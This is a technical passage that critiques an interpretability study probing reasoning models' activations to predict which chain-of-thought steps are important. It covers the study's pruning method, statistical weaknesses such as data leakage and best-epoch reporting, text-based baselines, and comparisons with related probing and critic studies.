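A prefix of 51 steps allows 2⁵¹ selections, over two quadrillion, so Nikankin and colleagues cannot test them all. They use gradients to decide which deletions to try. A gradient measures how quickly an output changes when an input changes slightly. For an earlier step $s_i$ and a later step $s_j$, they add up the probabilities $P_t$ that the model assigns to the tokens of $s_j$ and take the gradient of the sum with respect to $E_{s_i}$, the input vectors of the earlier step:

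$$I(s_i, s_j) = \left\|\frac{\partial \sum_{t\in s_j} P_t}{\partial E_{s_i}}\right\|_F$$

The Frobenius norm, marked *F*, is the square root of the sum of the gradient's squared entries. A high score means that a small change to the earlier step would strongly affect the model's predictions for the later one. The score also depends on length, so if two steps have equally large gradients at every token, a step of 40 tokens scores twice as high as a step of ten.

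Selection works backwards from the last step of the prefix, which is always kept. For each selected step, it adds the earlier steps with the most influence on that step, until they account for at least a share *t* of the total influence. Suppose the last step is step 5, and steps 1 to 4 influence it by 1, 5, 1 and 3. With *t* = 0.6, step 2 accounts for only half of the total, so step 4 is added too. The same procedure is then applied to the steps just added, and so on back to the beginning. Nikankin and colleagues try *t* = 0.1, 0.2, up to 1, and stop at the first value for which the selected steps are sufficient and attainable. Every step outside this selection gets the label *removable*.

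They then prune the selection. They rank its steps by average influence on later steps and try to delete them one at a time, starting with the least influential. If the remaining text still meets both thresholds, the deletion stands. Otherwise, they restore the step and move it to the back of the queue. They stop after a full pass through the queue without a deletion. The remaining steps form the core and get the label *important*.

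Greedy pruning of this kind may not find the shortest possible core. It stops when the samples indicate that no remaining step can be removed on its own, and deleting steps in a different order can produce a different core. Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, greedily prune single tokens instead of whole steps and report that attention scores can predict the order in which the tokens are removed.

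### How small the core is

To find out whether the influence scores help, Nikankin and colleagues compared them with two alternatives. One skips the selection stage and tries to delete all the steps of the prefix in random order. In the other, Gemini-2.5-Pro, a large model from Google, reads the text, picks out the steps that contribute to the answer and ranks them by importance. All three apply the same thresholds. These are the average sizes of the core on HARP, as a percentage of the prefix:

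| Model | Influence scores | Random order | Gemini's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 23.0 | 26.2 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 26.4 | 29.7 | 41.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 27.0 | 29.2 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek 14B | 28.1 | 32.1 | 40.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 26.3 | 24.1 | 35.3 |

Roughly three quarters of the steps in a typical prefix can be removed. Trying steps in random order shortens the prefix nearly as much as using the influence scores, so most of the reduction comes from trial and error. For DeepSeek-7B, the difference is 2.2 percentage points, or about one step in a prefix of 51. However, random order considers every step for individual removal, which gives it more chances to shorten the prefix, and it takes considerably longer to run.

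Nikankin and colleagues write that the influence-based method "consistently" yields the smallest cores. It does so in nine of ten cases when MATH-500 is included. The exception is Olmo 3 on HARP, where random order yields a smaller core. Even that exception is doubtful, because important steps make up 20.1% of Olmo 3's HARP prefixes in a separate count of labelled steps, not 26.3%, and both figures should describe the same core. The corresponding figures for DeepSeek-7B are 23.4% and 27.0%.

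Gemini's ranking leaves a larger core than random order in all ten cases. This poor result doesn't show that the text lacks the necessary information. The prompt describes an important step as one that contributes to the answer, directly or through another step, but a particular model may be able to skip a step that contributes. A careful mathematician might well keep too many steps for the same reason.

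### The steps in between

For DeepSeek-7B on HARP, 28.1% of prefix steps are removable and 23.4% are important. Pruning deleted the rest, about half of the steps, and Nikankin and colleagues leave these unlabelled. They reason that importance is a matter of degree and that the two extremes give the cleanest labels.

Leaving deleted lines unlabelled also helps with duplicates. If two lines both give the $400 that Chandler still needs, pruning may delete whichever it tries first, and the model then needs the other. Labelling the deleted line removable would give two nearly identical lines opposite labels. This still happens if one of the two lines is already missing from the selection before pruning starts.

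A probe's accuracy on these labels applies only to the clearer cases. The prefix is about half of the chain, and about half of the prefix's steps have labels, so only around a quarter of the steps in a typical DeepSeek-7B chain are in the data. A probe that is right on 80% of those steps could be much less accurate across a whole chain.

### Five samples

Nikankin and colleagues accept four correct answers out of five to allow for the occasional sampling error. But five samples are few. If the model's true success rate with a given selection is *p*, the selection passes with probability

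$$5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

A selection with a true rate of *p* = 0.7, below the intended standard, passes about 53% of the time. One at 0.5 still passes 19% of the time, while one at 0.9 fails 8% of the time. With 20 samples and the same 80% threshold, a selection at 0.7 would pass only 24% of the time. The filter for necessary chains has the same weakness in reverse. A question that the model answers correctly 30% of the time without reasoning has a 53% chance of counting as one that requires reasoning.

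Repeated testing makes lucky passes more likely. Suppose the success rate stays at 50% over ten successive prefixes. If the search tests each in turn, there is an 87% chance that at least one passes. The prefix then ends at a step that may have contributed nothing, but that step still gets the label *important* because the last step always stays in the core.

Chance can also make unneeded steps look important during pruning. If a deletion lowers the true success rate to 60% but passes the test anyway, the remaining steps no longer meet the required success rate. Each later attempt to delete an unneeded step therefore fails about two thirds of the time, although the step can be tried again when it comes back up in the queue.

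Random errors like these should lower a probe's score on steps it has not seen, so some of the probes' apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. A systematic bias, such as longer steps getting higher influence scores, could raise a probe's score because the probe can learn the bias. But influence scores cannot fully explain the probes' performance, since probes did about as well on labels from the random-order procedure, which does not use influence scores.

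## Training a probe to predict importance

Once the steps have labels, a probe can try to predict them from the model's activations. Nikankin and colleagues feed the question and the sufficient prefix back through the model in a single pass and record the activations at each labelled step. For every step, they then do the following:

1. Average the activations over the step's tokens, separately at each layer.
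2. Join the averages from all layers into one long list of numbers.
3. Feed the list to an MLP probe with 128 hidden units, which outputs the estimated probability that the step is important.

Suppose a model has two layers and a hidden size of 2, and a step has two tokens. The tokens' activations are (1, 0) and (3, 2) at layer 1, which average to (2, 1), and (2, −1) and (0, 1) at layer 2, which average to (1, 0). Joining the two averages gives (2, 1, 1, 0). A probe with two hidden units might use the weights (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, −2, 0, 1), which give 3 and −2, and the ReLU turns the −2 into 0. If both output weights are 1 and the offset is −1.6, the probe's estimate is σ(3 + 0 − 1.6) = σ(1.4), or about 0.80.

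Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty called binary cross-entropy, which is −log *p* for an important step and −log(1 − *p*) for a removable one. In the example, the penalty is 0.22 if the step is important and 1.62 if it is removable.

The real probe is far larger. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the joined list has about 100,000 numbers, so the probe's first layer has nearly 13 million weights. The averages in the paper imply roughly 11,000 important steps for this model on HARP. Nikankin and colleagues use an equal number of removable steps and train on 80% of the combined set of about 22,000. The first layer therefore has around 700 weights for each reasoning step in the training set. A probe this large could memorise its training labels, so only its score on the other 20% shows whether it can predict the importance of new steps.

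### How often the probe is right

The table gives the percentage of held-out steps that the probe classifies correctly, averaged over three random splits. The "random order" columns are for labels from random-order pruning.

| Model | HARP | HARP, random order | MATH-500 | MATH-500, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.0 | 82.6 | 83.8 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 80.6 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.1 |
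| DeepSeek 7B | 82.5 | 81.4 | 83.5 | 77.8 |
| DeepSeek 14B | 82.5 | 79.6 | 80.5 | 74.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 81.6 | 80.9 | 82.8 | 77.1 |

The main results barely depend on the model. The largest DeepSeek model has nine times as many parameters as the smallest, yet its probe does only two percentage points better on HARP and no better on MATH-500.

In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to MATH-500 problems, for example, the probe correctly classified "Let's analyze." as removable and "Let's compute vectors." as important. It classified "sqrt(3481) =?" as removable, but the pruning procedure had labelled that step important. The step contains a question and no result, so the label may well be wrong.

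### Predicting before the later steps exist

Because later text cannot affect a step's activations, Nikankin and colleagues describe importance as encoded *pre-hoc*, before the model continues the chain. This is correct about the activations, but it doesn't show that the model has already planned to use the step, since a probe could reach 80% without any such planning.

Some steps are removable because of what came before them. If the chain has already stated that Chandler needs $400, repeating the figure adds nothing, whatever follows. Detecting the repetition requires information about the earlier text, not a prediction of later steps. The probe could also rely on general regularities. Solutions usually go on to use a newly derived equation and rarely depend on a remark about checking a sign, so the type of step is a fairly good guide to its importance, even if the activations encode nothing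 about what comes next.

Real planning would add something beyond both of these, and there is a limit on how much any probe could detect. Suppose the model could continue from a given step in many ways, and the step turns out to be important in a share *q* of them. The activations at the step are the same in every case, so on that step no probe can be right more often than

$$\max(q,\,1-q)$$

If *q* is 0.6, the best possible accuracy is 60%. Nikankin and colleagues avoid this limit because their models always output the most likely token, which leaves only one continuation. The limit would apply to models in ordinary use, which sample their tokens.

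The study also selects steps in hindsight, using filters that depend on the finished chain and the correct answer. The reported accuracies don't measure how well the probe would work as a live monitor, which would have to score every step as it appeared, including steps in chains that later fail.

Scalena and colleagues come closer to live use with a related signal. They trained probes to recognise which stage of forming an answer the model had reached, and stopped the chain when the probe detected the commitment boundary, where the model settles on an answer. This shortened chains by up to 55% with negligible effect on performance. However, predicting whether a given step will matter later is harder than detecting whether the model has already settled on an answer.

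### Could the labels be circular?

The main labels are based partly on influence scores, which are gradients and so depend on the model's own weights and activations. A probe trained on the same activations might therefore learn to predict the size of the gradients without learning anything about the effect of removing a step.

Nikankin and colleagues tested this with the random-order labels. On HARP, the probes score between 79.6% and 82.6% on these labels, and the average over the five models is almost the same as with the main labels. What the probes detect on HARP therefore does not come from the gradients.

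On MATH-500, all five accuracies are lower than with the main labels, by 2.4 to 5.7 percentage points, though Nikankin and colleagues call them comparable. Part of the original accuracy may have come from the gradient ranking, or the random-order labels may be harder to predict. Random-order pruning has no selection stage, so presumably every step it deletes counts as removable, including the borderline steps and duplicates that the main labels mostly omit.

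Either way, the lowest score is still 74.9%, so circularity can explain only a small part of the result.

### Memorisation and selectivity

In a second control, Nikankin and colleagues assigned the labels at random, and the probes scored 50% on held-out steps, as expected. This rules out certain mistakes, such as evaluating the probes on steps they were trained on. It provides little evidence about whether the probes are too flexible. Random labels on individual steps contain no pattern that could carry over to new ones, so even a probe that had memorised its training set would score 50%.

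Hewitt and Liang designed a more demanding check, the *control task*. Their work concerned probes for grammatical properties such as parts of speech. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets an arbitrary label, and the label stays the same wherever the word occurs. If "dog" has label 3 in one sentence, it has label 3 in all of them. A probe can now do well on new sentences by remembering which word has which label, although the labels mean nothing. They defined *selectivity* as the difference between the two scores:

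$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose a probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 93% on the arbitrary labels. Its selectivity is only 4 percentage points, so the 97% may reflect little more than memorizing words. A probe that scored 95% and 70% would be better evidence that the activations encode parts of speech. Belinkov discusses this method in his review of probing.

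The random labels in the Nikankin study do not recur in this way, so the 30-point difference between 80% and 50% does not measure selectivity for importance. A proper control task would assign labels at random to something that recurs, such as the opening words of steps. All steps that begin with "So" might get one label and all steps that begin with "Let's" the other. If the probe learned these labels easily, it could just as easily learn to associate opening words with importance.

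Researchers have to judge how large a gap should count, but they can at least state their threshold. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), for example, counts a probe as using information in the hidden states only if the probe meets a defined margin, and it also records the comparisons that failed or were inconclusive.

### Steps from the same chain

Nikankin and colleagues write that they split "the labeled reasoning steps" 80/20, but they don't state whether they keep all the steps of a chain in the same set. If the split ignores chains, almost every held-out step has closely related steps from the same chain in the training set. On HARP, the DeepSeek-7B data contain about 24 labelled steps per chain after balancing, so around 18 other steps from a held-out step's chain would be in the training set.

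Researchers call this *data leakage*, and it could raise the score in at least two ways. First, a chain may repeat a sentence. If "He still needs 400" appears twice with the same label, one copy may be in the training set and the other in the evaluation set, where the probe could label it correctly by matching it to the first.

The second comes from differences between chains. On average, 23.4% of the steps in a DeepSeek-7B prefix are important, but the standard deviation across chains is 18 percentage points. Some chains must therefore have mostly important labels and others mostly removable ones. If 70% of the labelled steps were important in half of the chains and 30% in the other half, a probe that could identify a step's chain and always predicted that chain's more common label would be right 70% of the time. It would not need to distinguish any two steps within a chain. Identifying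 the chain should be easy from full-context activations, because they carry information about the question. It would be much harder from a step without its context, so leakage could also exaggerate the benefit of context.

Neither control in the study would detect the problem. Randomly labelling individual steps removes the differences between chains, while the random-order labels keep them. A control task in the style of Hewitt and Liang could also help if it gave every step in a chain the same arbitrary label. Any score above 50% would then measure how well the probe recognises chains.

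The best available hint about the size of the effect comes from a different task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered steps in the reasoning of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT and trained probes to predict whether the model would bypass the error or carry it forward. It kept all examples from the same question together when splitting the data, and dropping this precaution changed the results by at most two percentage points. The small change is reassuring, but that study had fewer than three labelled examples per solved question, compared with about 24 steps per chain here, so its probes had less to memorise about each question.

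A leak is unlikely to explain all of the 80%, particularly since probes on randomly initialised models could exploit the same leak to some extent, yet they score lower. It could plausibly account for several points, though. The code and data are public, so anyone can repeat the experiment with whole chains held out.

### Reporting the best epoch

The probe trains for 30 *epochs*, or passes through the data. Nikankin and colleagues evaluate it on the held-out steps during training and report its best accuracy in any epoch. They therefore use the same steps to choose a version of the probe and to measure its accuracy.

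The best score is partly luck. DeepSeek-7B has about 4,500 held-out steps on HARP, so the probe's accuracy in any one epoch has a standard error of roughly 0.6 percentage points. If the probe's true accuracy stayed constant and the errors in the 30 epochs were independent, the highest score would exceed the true accuracy by about two standard errors, or 1.2 points. On MATH-500, the same model has only about 560 held-out steps, and the excess would be 3.2 points. Averaging over three splits does not remove this excess, because each of the three scores is already a maximum.

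In practice the errors are far from independent, because every epoch uses the same held-out steps and the probe changes little between late epochs. The random-label control also suggests that picking the best of 30 epochs does not raise scores much. It used the same setup, so a large effect should have lifted its scores visibly above 50%, but Nikankin and colleagues report chance level.

They also chose the probe's architecture after comparing ten versions on these data. They say the version with 128 hidden units performs best in most cases, but it is best or joint best in only five of the ten combinations of model and problem set. They use it for every combination, including those where another version scored higher, so this choice can't have inflated the results much.

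Reporting the best epoch isn't unusual. *Drop the Act* (2026), which trains probes on labels from forced answers, does the same. Its areas under the ROC curve range from 0.924 on a set of school maths problems to 0.991 on a set of general-knowledge questions. This area is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. The usual remedy is to pick the epoch on a third set of steps, then evaluate once on the final set.

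### When important steps are rare

The probe's 80% accuracy is on balanced data, and it may be less useful as a detector on real chains, which are not balanced. Estimating the effect of this imbalance requires the probe's *sensitivity*, the share of important steps it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of unimportant steps it leaves unflagged. With equal numbers of important and unimportant steps, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Nikankin and colleagues report only the accuracy, so we assume both are 80%.

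Consequential steps, as Du and colleagues define them, are relatively rare. Assume that 1.8% of steps are important. In 1,000 steps there are then 18 important ones, and the probe flags about 14 of them. It also flags 20% of the other 982, which is about 196. Of the 210 or so flagged steps, only 14 are important. The *precision*, the share of flagged steps that really are important, is about 7%. With π for the share of important steps,

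$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)} = \frac{0.8\times0.018}{0.8\times0.018+0.2\times0.982}\approx 0.07$$

A rule that called every step unimportant would be right 98.2% of the time on the same data, and it would be useless.

Removability gives a less extreme result, because more steps are important under that measure. For DeepSeek-7B on HARP, the important steps make up roughly 12% of the whole chain, since the prefix covers only about half of it. If the probe were equally good on all the other steps in the chain, its precision would be about 35%. This estimate is optimistic, because the other steps include all the borderline cases.

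A user could raise the precision by flagging only steps with very high scores. A probe that has learned from balanced data behaves as if half of all steps were important. If its output *p* is an accurate probability under that assumption, the corrected probability is

$$p' = \frac{\pi p}{\pi p + (1-\pi)(1-p)}$$

If 1.8% of steps are important, *p* has to exceed 0.982 before a step is more likely to be important than not. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many important steps would score that high. A precision–recall curve would be more informative, because it shows the precision at every level of recall.

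The low precision matters less for some uses. If someone wants to find steps worth examining by resampling, 7% of the steps the probe flags are important, almost four times the share in the original chain. For deleting steps automatically, the errors that matter are the important steps the probe misses, which are one in five at 80% sensitivity.

### Predicting resampling importance

*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, listed at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning like the Nikankin study, aims to save the computation that resampling requires. Its probes predict importance as measured by resampling, the approach that Bogdan and colleagues used. According to the abstract, lightweight probes on a model's hidden representations identify important sentences with "reliable accuracy", but the abstract gives no figure to compare with the 80% for removability.

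The claimed saving in compute, many orders of magnitude, is plausible. A model with 7 billion parameters performs about 140 billion multiplications to process a 20-token step, and even a probe as large as the one in the Nikankin study adds only about 13 million. The training labels still require rollouts, so the saving comes when the probe scores many new chains.

According to the abstract, the fact that a probe can decode importance from activations also suggests that the resampling measures reflect genuine properties of the model's computation and not artifacts of the measurement. The inference is weak, because a probe can learn a measure's biases too, such as a tendency to give long sentences high scores.

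Testing a probe on a second measure of importance would give better evidence. Researchers could label the same steps by removability and by resampling, train a probe on one set of labels, and evaluate it on the other. A probe that had learned a quirk in its training labels should do badly on labels from a procedure without that quirk. Even a good probe could lose some accuracy, since the two measures disagree about some steps, such as a necessary calculation that the model always gets right.

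## Checking whether wording explains the result

A probe that labels 80% of steps correctly may have learned little more than which phrases go with important steps. Nikankin and colleagues therefore tested several text-based methods on the same task, from simple counts to a large commercial language model. None matched the probe on full-context activations. But the methods differ in their inputs and in how they learned the task, so the gaps in accuracy don't all have the same cause.

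| Method | Input | Training on the labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven surface features | Counts and phrase lists | Linear regression | Above 50%, well below the probe |
| TF-IDF | Short runs of words in the step | MLP | Below the probe |
| Sentence embedding | The step | MLP | Below the probe |
| ModernBERT | The step, with or without context | Fine-tuning | Below the probe, better with context |
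| Context-free activations | The step | MLP | 57–76% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | The step, or the whole chain | None | At most 60% |
| Full-context activations | The question, the earlier steps and the step | MLP | 80–84% |

### Counts, phrases and sentence vectors

Six of the surface features are numerical: the step's relative position, its length, how many numerals it contains, how many arithmetic symbols it contains, how similar its wording is to the problem's, and how similar its wording is to that of earlier steps. Each of the other five indicates whether the step contains a phrase from a fixed list. The lists cover filler ("hmm", "okay"), verification ("wait", "hold on"), planning ("we need", "my approach"), computation ("plugging in") and fact retrieval ("recall that").

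According to the abstract, the representation of importance "does not correlate" with surface features. The results are weaker than that. Each feature has a low correlation with the probe's predictions, and a regression on all of them beats guessing. Low individual correlations would prove little anyway, because weak features add up. If the features are uncorrelated with one another, the share of variance they explain together is

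$$R^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{11} r_i^2$$

so eleven features that each correlate at 0.2 with the probe's output would explain 44% of its variance.

The regression is the better test, and it does substantially worse than the probe. But it is a linear model, while the probe is an MLP. A linear model gives every additional token the same effect, so it could not capture, for example, a pattern where medium-length steps matter more than very short or very long ones. An MLP or a set of decision trees on the same eleven features would be a fairer comparison and would take almost no compute to train.

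The features are fairly crude. The verification list includes "let me re", which matches "let me recheck" but also "let me recall". More seriously, the redundancy measure averages a step's similarity to all earlier steps. Suppose step 41 repeats step 12 word for word and shares no words with the other 39. Its redundancy is only 1/40, or 0.025, which is lower than the score of a step that shares a few common words with every earlier step. Repetition is one of the main reasons a step can be removed, and this feature largely misses it. Taking the highest similarity to any single earlier step would detect it.

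*TF-IDF* represents a step by the words and phrases it contains, with more weight on those that are rare in the data. Nikankin and colleagues used up to 100,000 sequences of one to five words and trained an MLP with 128 hidden units, as in the standard probe. This method can pick up cues such as "let me check" without a predefined list. They also tried a *sentence embedding*, a vector produced by a small network trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. Both methods performed moderately. They process one step at a time, so neither can detect whether the $400 in the bicycle problem has come up before, and this missing context explains part of their shortfall.

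ModernBERT, a network built for classifying and retrieving text, is the only text method in the study that had both context and training. Nikankin and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict importance. It did better with context than without, but still worse than the probe. It may have scored lower because it handles algebra poorly. Even its largest version has fewer than half a billion parameters, while the reasoning models have between 1.5 and 20 billion and extensive training in mathematics. A stronger test would fine-tune a language model of similar size to the reasoning model on the same text and labels.

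### What the earlier text adds

Nikankin and colleagues obtained context-free activations by running the reasoning model on a single step, without the question or the earlier steps. The table shows the standard probe's percentage score on these activations and how many percentage points lower it was than with full context.

| Model | HARP | Loss | MATH-500 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.9 | 11.1 | 75.6 | 8.2 |
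| DeepSeek 1.5B | 56.7 | 23.9 | 57.6 | 22.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57.3 | 25.2 | 60.3 | 23.2 |
| DeepSeek 14B | 72.7 | 9.8 | 61.5 | 19.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 70.5 | 11.1 | 72.3 | 10.5 |

Nikankin and colleagues summarise the drop in accuracy when a step is read without its context as 10–20%, but on HARP it ranges from about 10 to 25 points. For gpt-oss-20b, Olmo 3 and the largest DeepSeek model, accuracy on HARP is about 70% from the step alone and a little over 80% with full context. Guessing gives 50%, so the step alone provides roughly two thirds of the improvement over guessing. Much of the signal in these models could therefore come from the step's own text.

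For the two smaller DeepSeek models, the isolated step is almost useless for predicting importance. It would be surprising if their wording revealed so much less about importance. Nikankin and colleagues tried ten kinds of probe on the context-free activations of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from a linear probe on averaged layers to an MLP with 4,096 hidden units. On HARP, all ten scored between 56.7% and 56.9%. Probes this different should not score so similarly unless the activations contain very little usable information, which suggests a technical problem.

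One possible cause is the first token. Many language models produce extremely large activations at the start of a text, whatever the first word is. When a step stands alone, its first token is the start of the text, and that token's huge vector may dominate the average over the step. The average would then depend mainly on the step's length, because the vector is divided by the number of tokens. Nobody seems to have checked this for these models, but leaving the first token out of the average would be an easy test. If this explanation is right, the losses of 23 to 25 points mostly reflect a poor way of encoding isolated sentences, and the context is worth closer to 10 points.

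Even a 10-point loss may be partly due to the possible data leakage discussed earlier, which would mainly help the full-context probe.

### A judge with no training

Gemini-2.5-Pro was by far the largest text reader in the study, yet it scored no more than 60%. Nikankin and colleagues asked it to classify 1,500 steps per model and problem set, half of them important. With that many steps, each score has a sampling error of about 2.5 percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the low scores.

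The judge had one advantage over the probe. The full-context prompt contains the whole chain with the target step marked, so the judge could check whether later steps use that step.

In other respects Gemini was at a disadvantage. Every other method learned from thousands of labelled steps, while Gemini received only a definition, which doesn't fully match the labels. By the prompt's definition, a step is non-removable if at least one later sentence would lose its logical basis without it. As in the ranking task, the DeepSeek model may be able to skip such a step. For example, the line that names the number of weeks *w* supports the next line, "16 times w equals 400", but the model could probably find 25 weeks without either. The opposite error can happen with the repeated $400. Each mention is removable by the prompt's definition, but pruning may keep one and label it important.

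The prompt also does not mention that half of the steps are important. Suppose the judge labelled 95% of the important steps correctly but only 25% of the removable ones, because it called too many steps important. Its accuracy would be 60%, but it could still be good at ranking steps and might do much better with a stricter threshold. Asking for a score from 0 to 100 instead of one word would have shown how well it ranks them. A few labelled examples in the prompt would also have helped to clarify what the labels mean.

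Nikankin and colleagues conclude that access to tokens alone is "likely insufficient". Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that one capable model, without training on these labels, does not reproduce them from that prompt.

### Usable information

All of these comparisons run into the point made at the start: activations are computed from the text, so they cannot contain information about importance that the text lacks. They can, however, make the information easier to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, gave this idea a precise form. Take a family $\mathcal{V}$ of readers, for example all MLPs of a certain size. Each reader *f* turns an input *x* into a probability for the label *z*. The uncertainty that remains for the best reader in the family is

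$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(z\mid x) = \min_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f(z\mid x)\right]$$

and the *usable information*, which they call predictive $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the reduction in uncertainty compared with the best reader that receives no input:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(x \to z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(z\mid x)$$

With equal numbers of important and removable steps, a reader without input has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a step is important. If a reader is right 80% of the time and always assigns 80% probability to its answer, 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain, so it has extracted 0.28 bits. A reader that is right 60% of the time and always assigns 60% probability extracts only 0.03 bits.

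Unlike ordinary mutual information, usable information can increase when a model processes a text. Let *u* and *v* be independent coin flips, and let the label be 1 when they differ. A linear classifier that receives *u* and *v* can do no better than guess, so the usable information is zero. Now let a model compute $h = |u - v|$. A linear classifier that receives *h* can recover the label perfectly, so the usable information is 1 bit. Since *u* and *v* already determine *h*, the model has only done a calculation that the classifier could not do.

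A reasoning model's layers may process importance in a similar way. Whether a step states a new quantity depends on that step and everything before it, and the model may compute this to predict the next words. A small probe can then read the result from the activations, while a classifier based on word counts would have to do the whole calculation itself.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a grammar probe's success has to be interpreted as showing how easily one can extract the grammatical information.

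For importance, this means that every result in the first table is specific to an input and a family of readers. The untrained judge is a single reader, not the best of any family, so its score sets only a lower limit on the usable information in the text, and this limit could be far below the true amount. Nikankin and colleagues provide direct evidence that a better reader exists. They passed one model's chains through a second model, and a probe on the second model's activations did about as well as a probe on the first's. The second model received only the text, so together with its probe it is a reader of text that matches the original result. This contradicts the claim in their introduction that importance "does not surface in token outputs".

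### Critics trained to find consequential steps

Du and colleagues tested text readers under much more favourable conditions. They labelled a step consequential if its advantage was above 0.1 or below −0.1. They compared untrained judges with *critics*, which are language models fine-tuned on the probabilities underlying the labels. Both came in four sizes, from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.6-27B. The critics learned from 80% of the data in five sets of maths problems and predicted, after each step, how likely the model was to end at its original answer. The difference between neighbouring predictions is the estimated advantage. Both judges and critics received the question, the correct answer, the full response and the step being assessed.

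Only about 2% of the steps are consequential, so Du and colleagues measured PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve. This is roughly the average precision going down the reader's ranking until every consequential step has been found. A random ranking scores about 0.02. A perfect score of 1 isn't achievable because the labels contain sampling noise. To estimate a realistic ceiling, Du and colleagues split the rollouts in half, estimated the advantages from one half and scored them against labels from the other.

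The untrained judges did poorly. On problems from the same sets as the training data, their scores rose with model size from 0.021 to 0.065. When Du and colleagues asked for the probability after each step and took differences, instead of asking for the advantage directly, the scores stayed near chance at every size. Fine-tuned critics based on the 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter models scored much higher, at about 0.25. An untrained judge's score is therefore evidently a poor measure of how much a trained model can find in the same text.

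The critics scored much higher on responses with a wrong final answer (0.28 to 0.30, against a ceiling of about 0.6) than on responses with a correct one (0.065 to 0.10, against a ceiling of 0.51 to 0.64). The difference is even clearer among the 0.5% of steps they ranked highest. In wrong responses, 55–60% of these steps were consequential, nearly matching the ceiling, compared with 8–16% in correct responses, where the ceiling was 72%.

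Du and colleagues suggest that wrong responses may be easier for the critics. The consequential step is often the one that states the final answer, and a critic can recognise such a step without understanding the reasoning. Giving the critics the correct answer probably helped too, since a step that arrives at a different number then stands out.

For correct responses, they argue that the text may hold little usable information, because even very capable readers found little and larger critics did no better than small ones. This is plausible, but other results in the study weaken the argument. Scores rose from 0.028 to 0.092 with larger critics when the target was the correct answer instead of the original one. Relative to chance, larger critics also did at least as well on correct responses as on wrong ones. The training method mattered too, since critics trained to predict advantage directly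 scored 0.006, near chance, while those trained on probabilities scored 0.028 to 0.058 at the same sizes. Better training or a larger critic might therefore find more information in the text.

Du and colleagues did not train a probe on activations, so their results don't show that activations would do any better. One comparison hints that they might not. Qwen3-1.7B generated most of the chains, and one of the critics was fine-tuned from that same model, with its score computed from the final hidden state. This critic did about as well as the one built from Qwen3.6-27B, so starting from the weights that generated the chain apparently brought no large advantage. The comparison is imperfect because the critic processes the text in a different arrangement, with the step repeated after the full response.

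### Why 0.10 and 80% don't compare

A PR-AUC of 0.10 and an accuracy of 80% are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. Nikankin and colleagues balanced their classes, whereas consequential steps are rare, which lowers PR-AUC even for a good classifier.

A rough conversion shows how much. Assume that a reader's scores for the two kinds of step follow bell curves of equal width, a distance *d* apart. On balanced data, the best threshold lies halfway between the curves, so

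$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi(d/2)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 80% implies *d* ≈ 1.68. If only 1.8% of steps are positive, a reader with that separation has a PR-AUC of about 0.24, slightly *below* what the critics achieved on wrong responses. Working backwards, the critics' 0.065 to 0.10 on correct responses would correspond to about 68–72% on balanced data. Real scores will not follow these curves exactly, but the apparent gulf between the two studies is mostly a matter of units.

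The tasks also differ in ways that no conversion can fix. Nikankin and colleagues leave out the borderline steps, while Du and colleagues keep every step with an advantage estimate. Unlike the probes, the critics receive the later steps and the correct answer. The chains also come from different models. Determining which input is better would require training a probe and a critic on the same labels, with the same steps held out.

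### Stricter controls for vocabulary

Overall scores don't show whether a probe relies on vocabulary. A probe could beat a word counter and still follow misleading words whenever they appear. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used stricter controls for a related property, the kind of operation that a passage of reasoning performs. The paper distinguishes eight operations, including recalling a formula, deduction, arithmetic and breaking a problem into parts. GPT-5 labelled the passages, and its label matched the majority of human annotators on 64 of the 84 passages checked.

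The first check was the usual comparison between word-based classifiers and a probe on the activations. For Qwen3-8B, the better of two word-based classifiers reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.849 and a PR-AUC of 0.549, while the probe reached 0.937 and 0.742. Position alone gave 0.718 and 0.279. The words were thus quite informative, though less so than the activations.

Next, for each target passage, they picked one passage with similar words but a different operation, and another with different words but the same operation. If the probe relied mainly on vocabulary, it should place the target closer to the passage with similar words. For all eight operations, the median result favoured the passage with the same operation, but the confidence interval excluded zero for only five.

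For a third control, Jeong and colleagues selected passages containing misleading words, ones strongly associated with a different operation. The probe still reached 0.919 and 0.848 on Qwen3-8B, and 0.884 and 0.789 on Qwen2.5-7B. To check whether the probe merely detected formulas, they also restricted the test to passages in which 50–75% of the tokens were digits or mathematical symbols. It did well overall, at 0.917 and 0.789, but was weaker on arithmetic, with a PR-AUC of 0.510 where chance was 0.204. Much of the probe's success on arithmetic may therefore come from detecting that a passage is full of numbers.

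These controls address word counting well. They can't show that activations contain something a good reader of the text would miss, because GPT-5 assigned every label by reading the text. Importance labels come instead from a model's behaviour after deletions, so the activations could contain information about importance that even the best reader of the text would miss.

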